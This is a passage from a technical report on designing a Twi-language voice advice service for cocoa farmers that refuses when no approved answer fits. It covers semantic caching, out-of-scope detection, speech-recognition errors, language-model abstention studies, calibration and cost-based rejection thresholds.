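If the maximum error rate is 5% and the stored answer has a 90% chance of being right, vCache asks the model for a fresh answer for half of the callers. It counts those answers as right by definition, and 90% of the other callers get a right answer from the store, so 95% of callers get a right answer overall. Because the chance that a stored answer is right is itself estimated from a limited number of observations, vCache asks the model more often when it has little evidence. Schroeder and colleagues report hit rates up to 12.5 times higher and error rates up to 26 times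 lower than the alternatives they tested, which used fixed thresholds or specially trained embeddings.

Under the guarantee, a reused answer counts as right if it agrees with the live model, even when the model is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this type and found that 62–92% of its reused answers were wrong when measured against the true answers. The cache met its guarantee, but the live model was wrong about as often.

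A service with approved answers would need people to make that judgement by listening to each question and deciding whether the text answered it, and it would need many such judgements for each text. For most texts, AgriVoice's small pilot would probably yield too few questions to fit a curve. A separate threshold for each text would not solve the ordering problem either. The three farmers in the earlier example were all matched against the same text, and no threshold for that text could have served all three correctly.

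### Questions just outside the supported list

The designers of many chat and telephone systems list the requests the system supports, known as intents, and train a classifier to assign each question to one of them. A question that fits none of the intents is called out of scope.

CLINC150, a benchmark that Stefan Larson and colleagues released in 2019, tests whether classifiers notice when a query fits none of the intents they support. It covers 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking and travel, and adds 1,200 queries that fall outside them. Classifiers at the time sorted supported queries well but struggled to recognise the out-of-scope ones.

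Some out-of-scope questions are harder to detect than others. If someone asks a cocoa service about a football score, even a weak classifier has a fair chance of detecting the mismatch. Kwaku's question about pale fibres is harder because it is about diseased pods, and the service supports several questions on that subject. In *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021), Jianguo Zhang, Kazuma Hashimoto and colleagues built test sets of queries like his, which fell within a supported area but matched no supported intent. They found that BERT and similar language models handled these queries poorly.

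The PayPal results suggest that newer embeddings still have this weakness. Most of COGNI's 146 unfit questions were about the same business as the stored ones but asked for something slightly different, and all of them passed the similarity threshold. A service that tests its refusals only with unrelated questions, such as football scores or weather forecasts, will therefore look much safer than it is.

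### When the transcript is wrong

In a voice service, the matcher works from the speech recogniser's transcript rather than the caller's actual words. Errors in the transcript often fall on the words that determine which answer fits.

Medicine names are a good example of this problem. For *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019) recorded 46 people saying the brand and generic names of the 50 most dispensed medicines in the United States, then played the recordings to three voice assistants.

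| | Brand names recognised | Generic names recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 91.8% | 84.3% |
| Siri | 58.5% | 51.2% |
| Alexa | 54.6% | 45.5% |

In many of the errors, the assistants replaced a drug name with ordinary words that sounded like it. Alexa turned atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, into "a tour of staten", and meloxicam, a painkiller, into "my lock's a cam". Some brand names are also easy to confuse because they sound exactly like common words, such as Singulair and "singular". Siri and Google Assistant always produced some interpretation, so every name they failed to recognise became a different word or phrase. Alexa sometimes gave no response, which is easier for a system to treat as a failure.

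Alexa and Siri recognised fewer medicine names from speakers with foreign accents than from speakers with Canadian accents. The rates were 41.7% and 53.0% for Alexa, and 48.8% and 57.0% for Siri. The gap for Google Assistant was small enough to be chance. The researchers identified every name by ear, but they knew which 50 medicines to expect.

These products have changed a lot since 2019, so the figures are a poor guide to how well they recognise English now. Speech recognisers for Ghanaian languages still had the same kinds of problems in 2025 and 2026, often on a larger scale. Mensah and colleagues found that frequent errors in Akan included replacing a word with a similar-sounding one and leaving out words that weren't in the training data.

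An Akan speech recogniser's accuracy depends heavily on what people are talking about. One trained on recordings about finance had a word error rate of about 10% on similar recordings, but over 90% on Bible readings, descriptions of pictures and short everyday sentences. An error rate from one subject is therefore a poor guide to another, and neither Mensah and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues tested farmers talking about cocoa.

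Training on more speech doesn't necessarily help if the recordings are on the wrong subject. Moore and colleagues trained a small recogniser on about 90,000 Bible recordings in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe, then tested it on young people's health topics. Its word error rate fell from 109.3% to 64.8% for Ewe, but only from 106.6% to 95.1% for Twi. They concluded that the main shortage was of checked recordings on the right subject, and suggested tens of hours per language as a reasonable next target.

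A word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, and very high rates often mean that the recogniser is inventing text. Moore and colleagues gave Twi Bible readings to Gemma 3n, a general-purpose Google model that accepts audio. Its error rate was 337.4%, and they describe its output as unrelated to the recordings. The next version, Gemma 4, did much better but still had an error rate of about 92.5%. Mensah and colleagues also saw error rates above 100% when they tested two recognisers based on OpenAI's Whisper on speech about finance, and they attribute such rates to the model producing long irrelevant passages or skipping large parts of the recording.

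The Whisper-based recognisers tended to write fluent Akan even when they were wrong. One turned the biblical name "Nebukadnezar" into "Neburankan", a plausible name. A recogniser based on Wav2Vec2, a different design, wrote "NebukaX". Mensah and colleagues argue that visibly broken output is safer in sensitive uses because a person reviewing the transcript can see the error.

The same is probably true for a matcher, although neither study tested one. A broken word is likely to lower the similarity score, so it would usually cause a false refusal. A fluent mistake may leave the score high, which could let a wrong answer through. If false acceptance is the greater concern, a service might therefore choose a recogniser whose errors are more often broken words, even if its overall error rate is slightly higher.

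Overall error rates also don't show which words are wrong. Afonja and colleagues (2024), cited by Moore and colleagues, found that recognisers with low overall error rates on accented speech made substantially more errors on medical terms. In a question about treatment, a mistake in the product's name matters far more than one in "please" or "the", because it can change the answer completely. Young people discussing sexual health in Ghanaian languages also often use euphemisms instead of formal terms. A recogniser trained on scripture has had few examples of these euphemisms, and a medical text is unlikely to contain them.

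A voice service can still be useful when its speech recogniser makes many errors. The best Twi recogniser in Moore and colleagues' comparison got most words wrong on health recordings but only 20.9% of characters, so many of the wrong words were close to the right ones. In the KasaHealth trial, which used a different, production recogniser, 35 of 50 people rated the transcripts good or excellent. A near-correct transcript may well be enough to find the right topic, but it is much less reliable for telling one chemical from another, or "spray" from "don't spray".

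The embedding model that Zou and colleagues used with GPTCache supports only English, so they had to leave out every question in another language. A Twi service needs an embedding model that handles Twi well, or it must first translate each transcript into English and risk the kind of error that turned cocoa into "chicken" in Neuralis' tests.

The worst case is a transcript that has lost a detail but still reads as a complete question. Suppose a farmer asks in Twi how much of a particular fungicide to mix into a tank of water, using its English brand name. The recogniser drops the name, leaving a question about how much fungicide to mix into a tank. The library has a text for exactly that question, but it was written for a different product. The similarity score could be a perfect 1. A verifier that reads the transcript would also approve the match, because the text answers the transcribed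 question and the brand name is only in the recording.

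## How can the system tell that no approved answer fits?

A similarity score can't reliably separate an approved answer that fits from a near-miss, so a cautious service runs several checks on each question and refuses if any fails. The pseudocode below shows one possible order. A check for emergencies should run before all of these checks.

```
transcripts = recogniser(recording)      # the best guess and its alternatives
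if speech confidence is too low: refuse

candidates = the five approved texts most similar to the best transcript
drop candidates below a minimum similarity
drop candidates that conflict with the question on a name, quantity, date or negation
if no candidates are left: refuse

choice = verifier(question, candidates, "none of these")
if choice is "none of these": refuse
if an alternative transcript leads to a different choice: refuse
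if choice is expired, locked or incomplete: refuse

if speech confidence × match confidence is below the threshold: refuse
read out choice
```

An error or timeout on any line also leads to a refusal, and the system should log which line caused each one.

### Checking the transcript

A recogniser scores many possible transcripts of a recording and normally outputs only the most probable one. The scores show how close the other transcripts came. Mehrabani, Thomson and Stern (2018), in *Practical Application of Domain Dependent Confidence Measurement for Spoken Language Understanding Systems*, used such scores on customer-service phone lines. The software passed any low-confidence result to a person, who worked out what the caller meant.

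Their confidence model used 17 features of the recognition process. Some summarised the scores of individual words, including the lowest in the sentence. The lowest score could matter on a farm line, because a recogniser may give every word a high score except the name of a chemical. Another feature compared the transcript with a "garbage" model, which the researchers had trained on noise and irrelevant speech. If the garbage model fits the recording almost as well as the transcript does, the transcript is probably unreliable. The researchers also let the recogniser choose any string of speech sounds, whether or not they formed words. If that string fits much better than the transcript, the caller may have used a word outside the recogniser's vocabulary, such as an English brand name in a Twi sentence.

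Comparing alternative transcripts is a more direct test. When callers read out account numbers, Mehrabani and colleagues compared the recogniser's two best guesses and treated any difference in the digits as a sign of doubt. A farm service could run its two or three best transcripts through the matcher. If one contains "spray" and another "don't spray", and they match different approved answers, the system can't determine which question the farmer asked. The difference probably doesn't matter if they match the same answer.

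These checks miss errors the recogniser makes with high confidence and errors that appear in every alternative. The features also come from an older kind of recogniser. A service built on a newer recogniser would have to find out which equivalent features it provides and whether they predict errors in Twi.

### Comparing the details

The similarity check is now only a pre-filter. It uses little computation to discard unrelated questions, such as those about football scores, so its minimum similarity score can be fairly low. It may also discard fitting texts when a caller uses unusual words. PayPal's COGNI reduces this risk by first rewriting synonyms into standard terms, using a list of more than 150 entries. A cocoa service would need a similar list of local disease names and chemical brands.

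The gap between the top two scores gives another clue. If one text scores 0.86 and the next 0.84, they match almost equally well, and the question may fall somewhere between them. But a large gap doesn't prove that the top text fits. If a farmer asks about spraying a diseased pod, a text about removing it may score far above everything else in the library. A small gap can also be harmless, for example when editors have written two texts with the same advice. It therefore makes more sense for a small gap to lower the match confidence than to trigger an automatic refusal. Mehrabani and colleagues did something similar for callers' opening requests by feeding the three highest scores from their request classifier into the confidence model.

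Each approved text needs a record of the product, quantity and period it covers, and of whether it tells farmers to do something or avoid it. The software next extracts the same details from the question and drops any text that conflicts with them. This catches the swapped products, outdated prices and negated questions that the similarity check misses.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the question leaves out a detail. In the earlier example, where the fungicide question lost its brand name, software that looks only for conflicts finds none and reads out the wrong dose. Software that requires the question to name the product refuses or asks which product the farmer has. This rule will sometimes inconvenience a farmer whose question was clear from context, but that seems acceptable for chemical doses. Requiring the name would be a bad rule for diseases, because many farmers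 describe what they see and don't know what the disease is called.

Comparing details works only for the kinds of detail the designer anticipated. If the records have no field for symptoms, the software won't detect that Kwaku asked about pale fibres.

### Reading the question and the text together

The verifier can detect that no approved answer fits because it processes the caller's question and the whole approved text together. It might be a language model instructed to list what the caller wants to know, copy out the sentence that answers each part, and then return either the text's identifier or the code for "none of these". Without that code, the model has to pick a text, so the caller gets the closest one. Ordinary software can confirm that the copied sentence appears in the approved text, but not that it answers the question.

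Asking for a sentence from the text for each part of a question helps when the text answers only half of it. If a farmer asks how much of a product to mix and how long to wait before harvesting, a text on mixing answers only the first part.

A text can also depend on a fact that the caller hasn't mentioned. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the correct rule, which requires two years of continuous service, and answers yes, although the person has been with their employer for only fourteen months. Baidya argues that a system should choose between answering, asking if the caller could supply the missing fact, and abstaining if no reply from the caller would help. On a farm line, asking "Which product do you have?" may save an officer a call, but no follow-up question will help if the library contains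 nothing on the subject.

The last check on the text itself is whether it is still approved, in date and complete. This check comes last because removing expired texts at the start would move the next most similar text to the top, and that text is likely to be a near-miss. If expired texts stay in the comparison, the system can recognise that the right answer exists but is out of date, then refuse and alert the editor. A blank expiry date or a missing approval should count as a failure. The check would still miss a cocoa-buying rule that changed this morning if nobody had yet updated the record.

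### Kwaku's question

The table shows the result of each check on Kwaku's question, using invented scores and assuming an accurate transcript. The system would stop at the verifier, but the last two rows show what the later checks would have found if the verifier had approved the black pod text.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech confidence | The recogniser is fairly sure of every word, including "pale fibres". The question passes. |
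| Minimum similarity | The black pod text scores 0.86 and a text on a chemical treatment scores 0.84. Both pass. |
| Gap between the top two | The gap is only 0.02, which lowers the match confidence. |
| Names, quantities, dates and negation | The chemical text covers one product and Kwaku named none, so the system drops it. The black pod text stays. |
| Verifier | The black pod text contains nothing about pale fibres. The verifier returns "none of these", and the system refuses. |
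| Alternative transcripts | They all mention fibres and would lead to the same text. |
| Expiry and completeness | The black pod text is approved and in date. |

Only the verifier stops the near-miss outright, and even it can fail if the recogniser loses the words "pale fibres". Kwaku then appears to ask only what to do about a pod that looks bad inside. The verifier may find a sentence in the black pod text about removing diseased pods and approve it. The system could still catch the mistake if an alternative transcript kept the missing words. The length of the recording might also help, since a long voice note with a short transcript suggests that the recogniser skipped something. Mehrabani and colleagues included the amount of speech in the recording among their features.

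### Requiring every check to pass

COGNI reuses a stored answer only if the new question passes the similarity pre-filter and then matches the stored question in entities, intent and polarity. The stored answer must also be recent enough. COGNI runs the checks that need the least computation first and treats a failure at any point as a non-match.

In the test described earlier, similarity alone would have let through all 146 questions that needed a different answer. The full set of checks rejected all of them: 62 with a changed entity, 36 with a different intent, 30 with a reversed meaning and 18 edge cases. Of the 54 valid matches, 47 passed the similarity pre-filter, and COGNI's later checks kept all 47. Those later checks added about 20 milliseconds. Rathore and colleagues report that each check caught some questions that no other check did, but they don't say how many.

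After zero errors in 146 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, by the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. But Rathore and colleagues produced the 146 questions from just 38 handwritten ones, so many are variations on one another. With 38 independent questions, the limit would be about 8%. The researchers also built the test around the kinds of mistake the checks were meant to catch, so questions that go wrong in some other way might get through more often.

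The result may not carry over easily to a farm line. PayPal's employees type questions about regions, quarters and business measures, all of which software can list in advance, whereas farmers describe what they see. COGNI also tests whether two questions mean the same thing, not whether an answer fits, so a service copying it would need a list of the questions each approved text answers.

Even good checks can together reject many texts that fit. If five checks each wrongly reject 3% of fitting texts, and their mistakes are unrelated, the system rejects about 14% of them, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. Adding checks can also catch fewer near-misses than expected. Two checks that each miss 10% of near-misses would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but if both read the same faulty transcript, they may well make the same mistakes.

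*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a simpler design for questions about American tax documents. The system searches 10,491 passages and refuses if the one most similar to the question scores below a threshold. For most answerable questions, the top passage scored above 0.55. If the top passage meets the threshold, a small language model writes an answer with citations, and software checks that each paragraph has a citation in the right format. The system also refuses if the model repeatedly fails that check. Similarity is therefore the main safeguard, and no automatic check tests whether the passage answers the question.

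In a test with 55 questions, human reviewers found unsupported claims in 1.8% of the results and put "abstention accuracy" at 88.0%. The second figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. If it is the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused, the system answered about one in eight of them. If it is the share of refusals that were appropriate, about one in eight refusals was unnecessary, and the figure doesn't show how often the system answered when it should have refused.

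The low rate of unsupported claims is weak evidence that the system avoids near-misses, because an answer that accurately reports California's residency rules to someone asking about New York's would count as supported. The documents cover both states, so a question about one could easily score well against text about the other. Shanivendra compared the design with alternatives only by argument, without running them on the same questions. The COGNI and tax results aren't directly comparable, but the COGNI test shows much better what happens when the library contains many similar texts.

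### Combining speech and match confidence

Two fairly confident steps can produce a less confident answer. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the transcript is right and, if it is right, a 97% chance that the chosen text fits:

0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92

If the service requires 95% confidence before it answers, this answer would pass a separate check of each number but fail a check of the combined figure.

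The calculation assumes that a wrong transcript always yields a wrong answer. The full formula has a second term:

chance of a fitting answer = (chance the transcript is right × chance the text fits if it is right) + (chance the transcript is wrong × chance the text fits anyway)

Many transcription errors are harmless, such as mishearing "please". If 60% of wrong transcripts still led to a fitting text, the second term would add 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03, and the total would be about 0.95. Leaving out this term makes the system more cautious, which is sensible if nobody has measured that percentage.

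This assumption could make the service useless for Twi. At the word error rates Moore and colleagues measured, hardly any long voice note would have a perfect transcript. If only one in ten did, the combined confidence could average at most 0.10, and the system would refuse almost everyone. The speech figure should instead estimate the chance that the recogniser got the decisive words right, such as the product, the symptom and any "not". To measure that chance, Twi speakers would have to check a sample of transcripts against the recordings.

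The match figure also has to come from questions with correct transcripts. A figure from ordinary calls already includes the effect of speech-recognition errors, so multiplying would count them twice.

Raw scores need even more care. Baidya multiplies four signals: the best similarity score, the share of the question's terms that appear in the retrieved documents, and two numbers that fall as the question becomes more ambiguous or the documents disagree more. One very low signal usefully pulls the product down. Four signals of 0.9 give 0.66, but this isn't a 66% chance of being right, because a similarity score isn't a probability.

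Mehrabani and colleagues trained a model on the speech and meaning features together instead of multiplying scores, using calls that people had labelled. They had about 15,000 responses to "how may I help you?". With the system rejecting one response in five, adding the meaning features cut errors among the accepted responses by about 30%, compared with speech features alone. The reduction was about 28% for account and phone numbers and 72% for yes-or-no answers. For the open question, the request classifier's top score alone was a better guide than all the speech features combined. A new service won't have thousands of labelled calls, so it may have to start by multiplying the scores.

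### Will a language model choose "none of these"?

A verifier is useful only if it will reject every candidate when none fits, and language models often fail to do this. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 227 questions for which the retrieved documents covered the right topic but didn't contain enough information to answer. These are near-misses as this report uses the term. Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often, at 42.7%, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused only 6.6% of the time. The questions were based on real queries to business systems in fields such as medicine, law and energy. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample of 150.

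Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in *AbstentionBench*, a broader test of 20 models with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight. Some models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but some almost never abstained on a set of medical questions. Making the models larger had almost no effect. When the models did abstain, they were usually right. If the same holds for verifiers, a service can trust "none of these" more than "this text fits".

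It is less clear whether a model should reason at length before deciding. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their working often showed doubt, but they then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. More reasoning made answers more accurate but generally didn't improve abstention, and often made it worse.

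Miao and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version. The results may differ because the models in their test had documents to check the question against, whereas many AbstentionBench questions came with none. Differences in training may also play a part. A team choosing a verifier should probably test both the reasoning and standard versions on the team's own near-misses.

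In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to refuse increased abstention without many more needless refusals. The results in EnterpriseRAG were weaker, with only 2 of the 13 models refusing significantly more often when questions came with explicit instructions for handling missing or conflicting evidence. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the instructions at random, so the questions with and without them may have differed in other ways.

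All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more readily. The models in both tests had to write replies. Neither study tested a verifier that can only return an identifier or "none of these", which is a narrower task. The figures are a reason to measure a verifier's refusals before relying on it, but they don't predict its error rate.

Better search doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. When Baidya improved the search, added a step that reordered the results and had the model review its own answer, the rate of made-up answers rose from about 43% to 52%. This is probably because better search finds more convincing near-misses, and a model that tends to answer will use them.

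Training a model to refuse has worked better, though not well enough to rely on alone. Baidya trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 9,000 examples of when to answer, ask or abstain. The system then abstained in 58.1% of the cases where it should have, up from 13.3%, and made-up answers fell to about 34%. Baidya concludes that only training can produce this behaviour. But three untrained designs are thin evidence for such a general claim, and COGNI rejected its near-misses with checks outside the model that wrote the answers.

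The details of the training matter too. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a small model both for saying "I don't know" and for explaining what was missing. Leaving aside a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
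| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

The trained model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable ones. An extension officer could also use the explanation to learn what the approved texts don't cover.

But these rewards would suit an approved-answer service badly. On an answerable question, a wrong answer loses no points and a refusal loses one, so the model should guess. Suppose it has a 50% chance of answering correctly if an answer exists, and would correctly explain what is missing if none does. Refusing then scores higher on average only if the model estimates a less than 40% chance that the question has an answer. Liang and colleagues added the refusal penalty to stop the model from refusing too much, which is a reasonable aim for a general assistant. But if a wrong chemical dose is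 worse than a wait for the officer, an approved-answer service would need to penalise wrong answers more than refusals.

### Can the verifier's stated confidence be trusted?

The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in a match is to ask it. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which the confidence that models expressed in words was a poor guide to accuracy, or became one on new kinds of question. They also cite work suggesting that training can make this stated confidence more accurate, and that larger models give better estimates with the right prompt.

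Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, compared asking a model with examining its internal workings. They tested four small open models on questions accompanied by a document that might be wrong. Each model could answer from memory, rely on the document or say "I don't know". When one prompt asked it to judge whether the document was reliable, Llama-3.2-3B answered almost every question and got 67.3% of them wrong.

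Their own method, SABER, records the model's internal activity as it processes the question and reviews its own reasoning. A small separate predictor uses this record, not the model's statements about itself, to estimate whether each answer is right. Of the answers given with SABER, 12.9% to 17.2% were wrong, depending on the model, compared with 28.8% to 44.8% for the prompting method with the best overall score.

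Some of that difference arose because SABER answered fewer questions. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it answered 58.5%, compared with 81.6% for the prompting method. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted SABER to answer the same share as the prompting method, it still made 19% to 53% fewer errors. SABER's predictor had also learned from examples with known right answers, which the prompting method had not, so the comparison doesn't show how much using the model's internal activity helped. SABER needs access to that activity, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. It also got at least one in eight of its answers wrong.

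A service can test its verifier's stated confidence on real questions. Staff collect the questions, let the system choose a text for each, and have someone who knows farming listen to the recording and judge whether the text fits. They group the results by the verifier's confidence. Suppose the verifier gave about 97% confidence for 100 matches, but only 80 of them fitted. If those 100 transcripts were correct, the service should use 0.80 instead of 0.97 in the earlier calculation. With a 95% chance of a correct transcript, the combined confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

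## Where should the line between answering and refusing be drawn?

The checks produce a single figure, the combined confidence that the chosen text fits the question. Earlier examples used a 95% threshold for this figure without justifying that choice. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

### Weighing a wrong answer against a refusal

In 1970, Chow published the basic rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. His model sets one penalty for a wrong classification and another for declining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the best strategy is to decline whenever the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for declining.

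For a service with approved answers, let W be the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a refusal. A right answer costs nothing. If the chance that the text fits is p, reading it out has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The service should therefore answer only if

(1 − p) × W < R

which is the same as

p > 1 − R/W

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so R, the loss from a refusal, can be set to 1. If a wrong answer is as bad as 20 refusals, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If it is as bad as 200, the threshold is 0.995. An answer with a combined confidence of 0.92 is below both thresholds. Even at the lower one, giving that answer has an expected loss of 0.08 × 20, or 1.6, compared with 1 for refusing.

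A text on drying beans and a text on fungicide doses should therefore have different thresholds, even if the matcher is equally accurate on both. vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored question, but it does not account for how harmful a mistake would be.

To set the ratio, the service could ask its agronomist how many farmers she would keep waiting for a day to stop one farmer from hearing a particular text by mistake. Her answer will be rough, but most people can tell whether their number is closer to 5 or to 200. A ratio would also settle the comparison of Siri with Alexa in Bickmore and colleagues' study. Siri's 50 or so extra harmless actions per 100 tasks outweighed its 19 extra harmful ones only if a harmful action was less than about 2.6 times as bad as going without a harmless one. Most of the harmful actions could have been fatal, so that ratio seems far too low.

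The harm from a refusal also varies, from small if an officer replies the same afternoon to large if nobody replies for a week. With W at 20, raising R from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75. Under this rule, an understaffed service should accept a higher risk of giving a wrong answer, which is correct only if the staffing can't change. A manager who can shorten the wait should do that before lowering the threshold.

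### When the officer may also be wrong

The rule so far assumes that a refused caller eventually gets a right answer. Suppose instead that the officer's reply is wrong with probability h, and that her mistakes cost as much as the assistant's. A refusal then costs R + hW, and the service should answer if

(1 − p) × W < R + hW

or

p > 1 − R/W − h

If the officer is wrong 5% of the time (h = 0.05), the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90 when W is 20, and from 0.995 to 0.945 when W is 200. However large W becomes, the threshold never rises above 1 − h, because it makes little sense to require 99.5% confidence from the assistant when the alternative is a person who is right 95% of the time.

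The assumption that mistakes by the assistant and by an officer do equal harm is fair when the farmer would act the same way on either reply, since spraying the wrong product does the same damage whoever recommended it. But an officer can ask for a photograph, say that she is unsure or call back the next day to correct herself, so her mistakes may do less harm. If they do half as much, the term h becomes h/2, and the threshold for W = 20 is 0.925.

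The value of h also has to fit the questions it is applied to. The officer's overall error rate is misleading if she mostly receives the hard ones. It may be misleading in the other direction when the assistant's doubt comes from a poor transcript, because a Twi-speaking officer can listen to the recording. Until somebody has checked a sample of her replies, the cautious choice is to set h to zero. A guess of 10% would lower the first threshold to 0.85, and a service under pressure to answer more questions could choose such a guess for that reason.

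### Estimating the costs from recorded conversations

Designers of telephone systems often set thresholds by convention. Nuance's speech recogniser, widely used in the 2000s, had a default threshold of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, and its manual strongly advised against changing it. Other designers assumed that a misunderstanding was as bad as a false refusal, or twice as bad.

*A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) estimated the costs from data instead. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) gives the details. In the study, 46 people each attempted up to ten booking tasks with RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms by voice, producing 449 conversations and 8,278 user turns. Annotators transcribed the speech and recorded whether each booking succeeded. The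 researchers compared the transcripts with the recogniser's output to count how many items of information, such as a date or a room size, the system got right and wrong in each turn.

Bohus then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the odds of a successful booking from those counts. Its weights measure how much each correct item helped and each wrong item hurt. He wanted separate weights for different points in the conversation, but RoomLine had 71 states, and 449 conversations were far too few to estimate two weights for each. He sorted the states by hand into three groups instead.

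| What the system had just asked | Benefit of a correct item | Harm of a wrong item | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open question, such as "How may I help you?" | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| A yes-or-no question | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| A question about a specific detail, such as the start time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

To find the best threshold, he simulated different values and chose the one that maximized benefits minus harms. During the study, RoomLine had used 0.3 everywhere. For questions about details, raising the threshold to 0.61 would cut wrong items from 0.25 to 0.17 per turn and correct ones from 0.72 to 0.66. The gain is 0.08 × 3.56, or about 0.28, and the loss is 0.06 × 2.53, or about 0.15, so the stricter threshold is better. After an open question, the best policy was to accept everything.

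The model predicted that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.75% to 87.16%. Bohus didn't test this on new callers, and he noted that different thresholds might change how people talk to the system. The individual estimates are also less certain than they appear in the table. Only the harm of 3.56 was clearly different from zero, so he could not establish from the data that wrong items did any harm after open or yes-or-no questions. However, when he split the conversations in half and repeated the analysis, each half gave the same three thresholds.

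A farm service could borrow the idea of grouping. AgriVoice's agronomist might sort the texts into general advice, disease advice and chemical doses, and set a threshold for each. The regression would be harder to borrow. RoomLine's designers knew by the end of the call whether the booking had succeeded, and a caller could correct a misheard date before then. But a farmer who hears the wrong dose may not discover the mistake for weeks, and may never report it to the service. For rare and serious harm, the service will probably have to rely on an expert's judgement instead of data.

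### Asking before answering

Instead of answering or refusing, an assistant can check what the caller meant. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, worked out when checking is worthwhile, using 2,007 utterances from 16 people as a voice system guided them through a simulated city. He measured all effort in syllables, because the total number spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction.

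When a user asked for directions to an ATM and the system misheard the destination, recovering took about 262 extra syllables on average. Refusing a request it had heard correctly wasted only about 15. The system could also ask "An ATM?", which took a few syllables but failed to get a confirmation in 33% of the cases where the system had heard correctly. With Skantze's figures, the system adds the fewest syllables on average if it refuses below a confidence of about 0.47, asks between 0.47 and 0.96, and accepts above that. When a user mentioned seeing a two-storey building, a mistake added far fewer syllables, so asking was never worthwhile and the system should accept anything above about 0.71.

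Skantze also considered repeating the doubtful word and carrying on, as in "OK, a red building, can you see a tree?" When the word was wrong, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. He suggests that they may not have recognised what these short repetitions were for. An approved-answer service that opens with "Here is our advice on black pod" may also be relying on callers to object if the topic is wrong.

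A direct question is safer, but it mainly guards against speech errors. Kwaku can confirm that he said "pale fibres", but not that the black pod text covers them, because he hasn't heard it. Skantze had not yet tested his thresholds in a working system. On WhatsApp, the answer to a clarifying question might take an hour rather than two seconds.

### Why the confidence figure has to be calibrated

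Chow's rule compares the probability that an answer is right with a threshold, so it works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the matches it gives 90% confidence, 90% should be right.

An earlier example had a verifier that gave 97% confidence to matches of which only 80% fitted. With W at 20, the rule would let all those answers through, each with an expected loss of 0.20 × 20 = 4, four times the loss from refusing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) made the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and refusals if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed separate thresholds for different classes as a partial remedy. Skantze likewise warned against treating a recogniser's confidence score as a probability, though he assumed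 a designer could convert the score into one.

The conversion can be as simple as replacing 0.97 with 0.80 after staff have checked a sample of matches. But the corrected figure applies only to callers like those in the sample, as Bohus found with RoomLine. After open questions, RoomLine falsely refused 17.4% of what people said, compared with about 2% elsewhere. Bohus thought the cause was the earlier calls used to train the confidence model. Many of those callers had been exploring what the system could do, and their long sentences were usually requests it couldn't handle, so the model learned to give long sentences low confidence scores. People in the later study wanted to book a room, and their long sentences were usually fine.

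The same thing could happen to a farm line that developers test by recording short, tidy questions in an office. A real voice note such as Kwaku's would be longer and less orderly, and its confidence score might mean something different.

Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration for one group. Suppose three quarters of callers speak one Twi dialect and the rest speak another. If matches with a 90% confidence score fit the question 95% of the time for the first group and 75% of the time for the second, the average is still 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated system may not be useful. If 70% of all matches fit and the system gives every match a score of 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate good matches from bad ones.

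### Coverage and selective risk

Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, but also reduces coverage. The invented results below are for a calibrated system given 10,000 questions. The last two columns count each refusal as 1 and each wrong answer as 20 or 200.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost, W = 20 | Total cost, W = 200 |
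|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10,000 | 2,400 | 100% | 24.0% | 48,000 | 480,000 |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 300 | 70% | 4.3% | 9,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.90 | 6,000 | 150 | 60% | 2.5% | 7,000 | 34,000 |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 74 | 50% | 1.5% | 6,480 | 19,800 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 14 | 30% | 0.5% | 7,280 | 9,800 |
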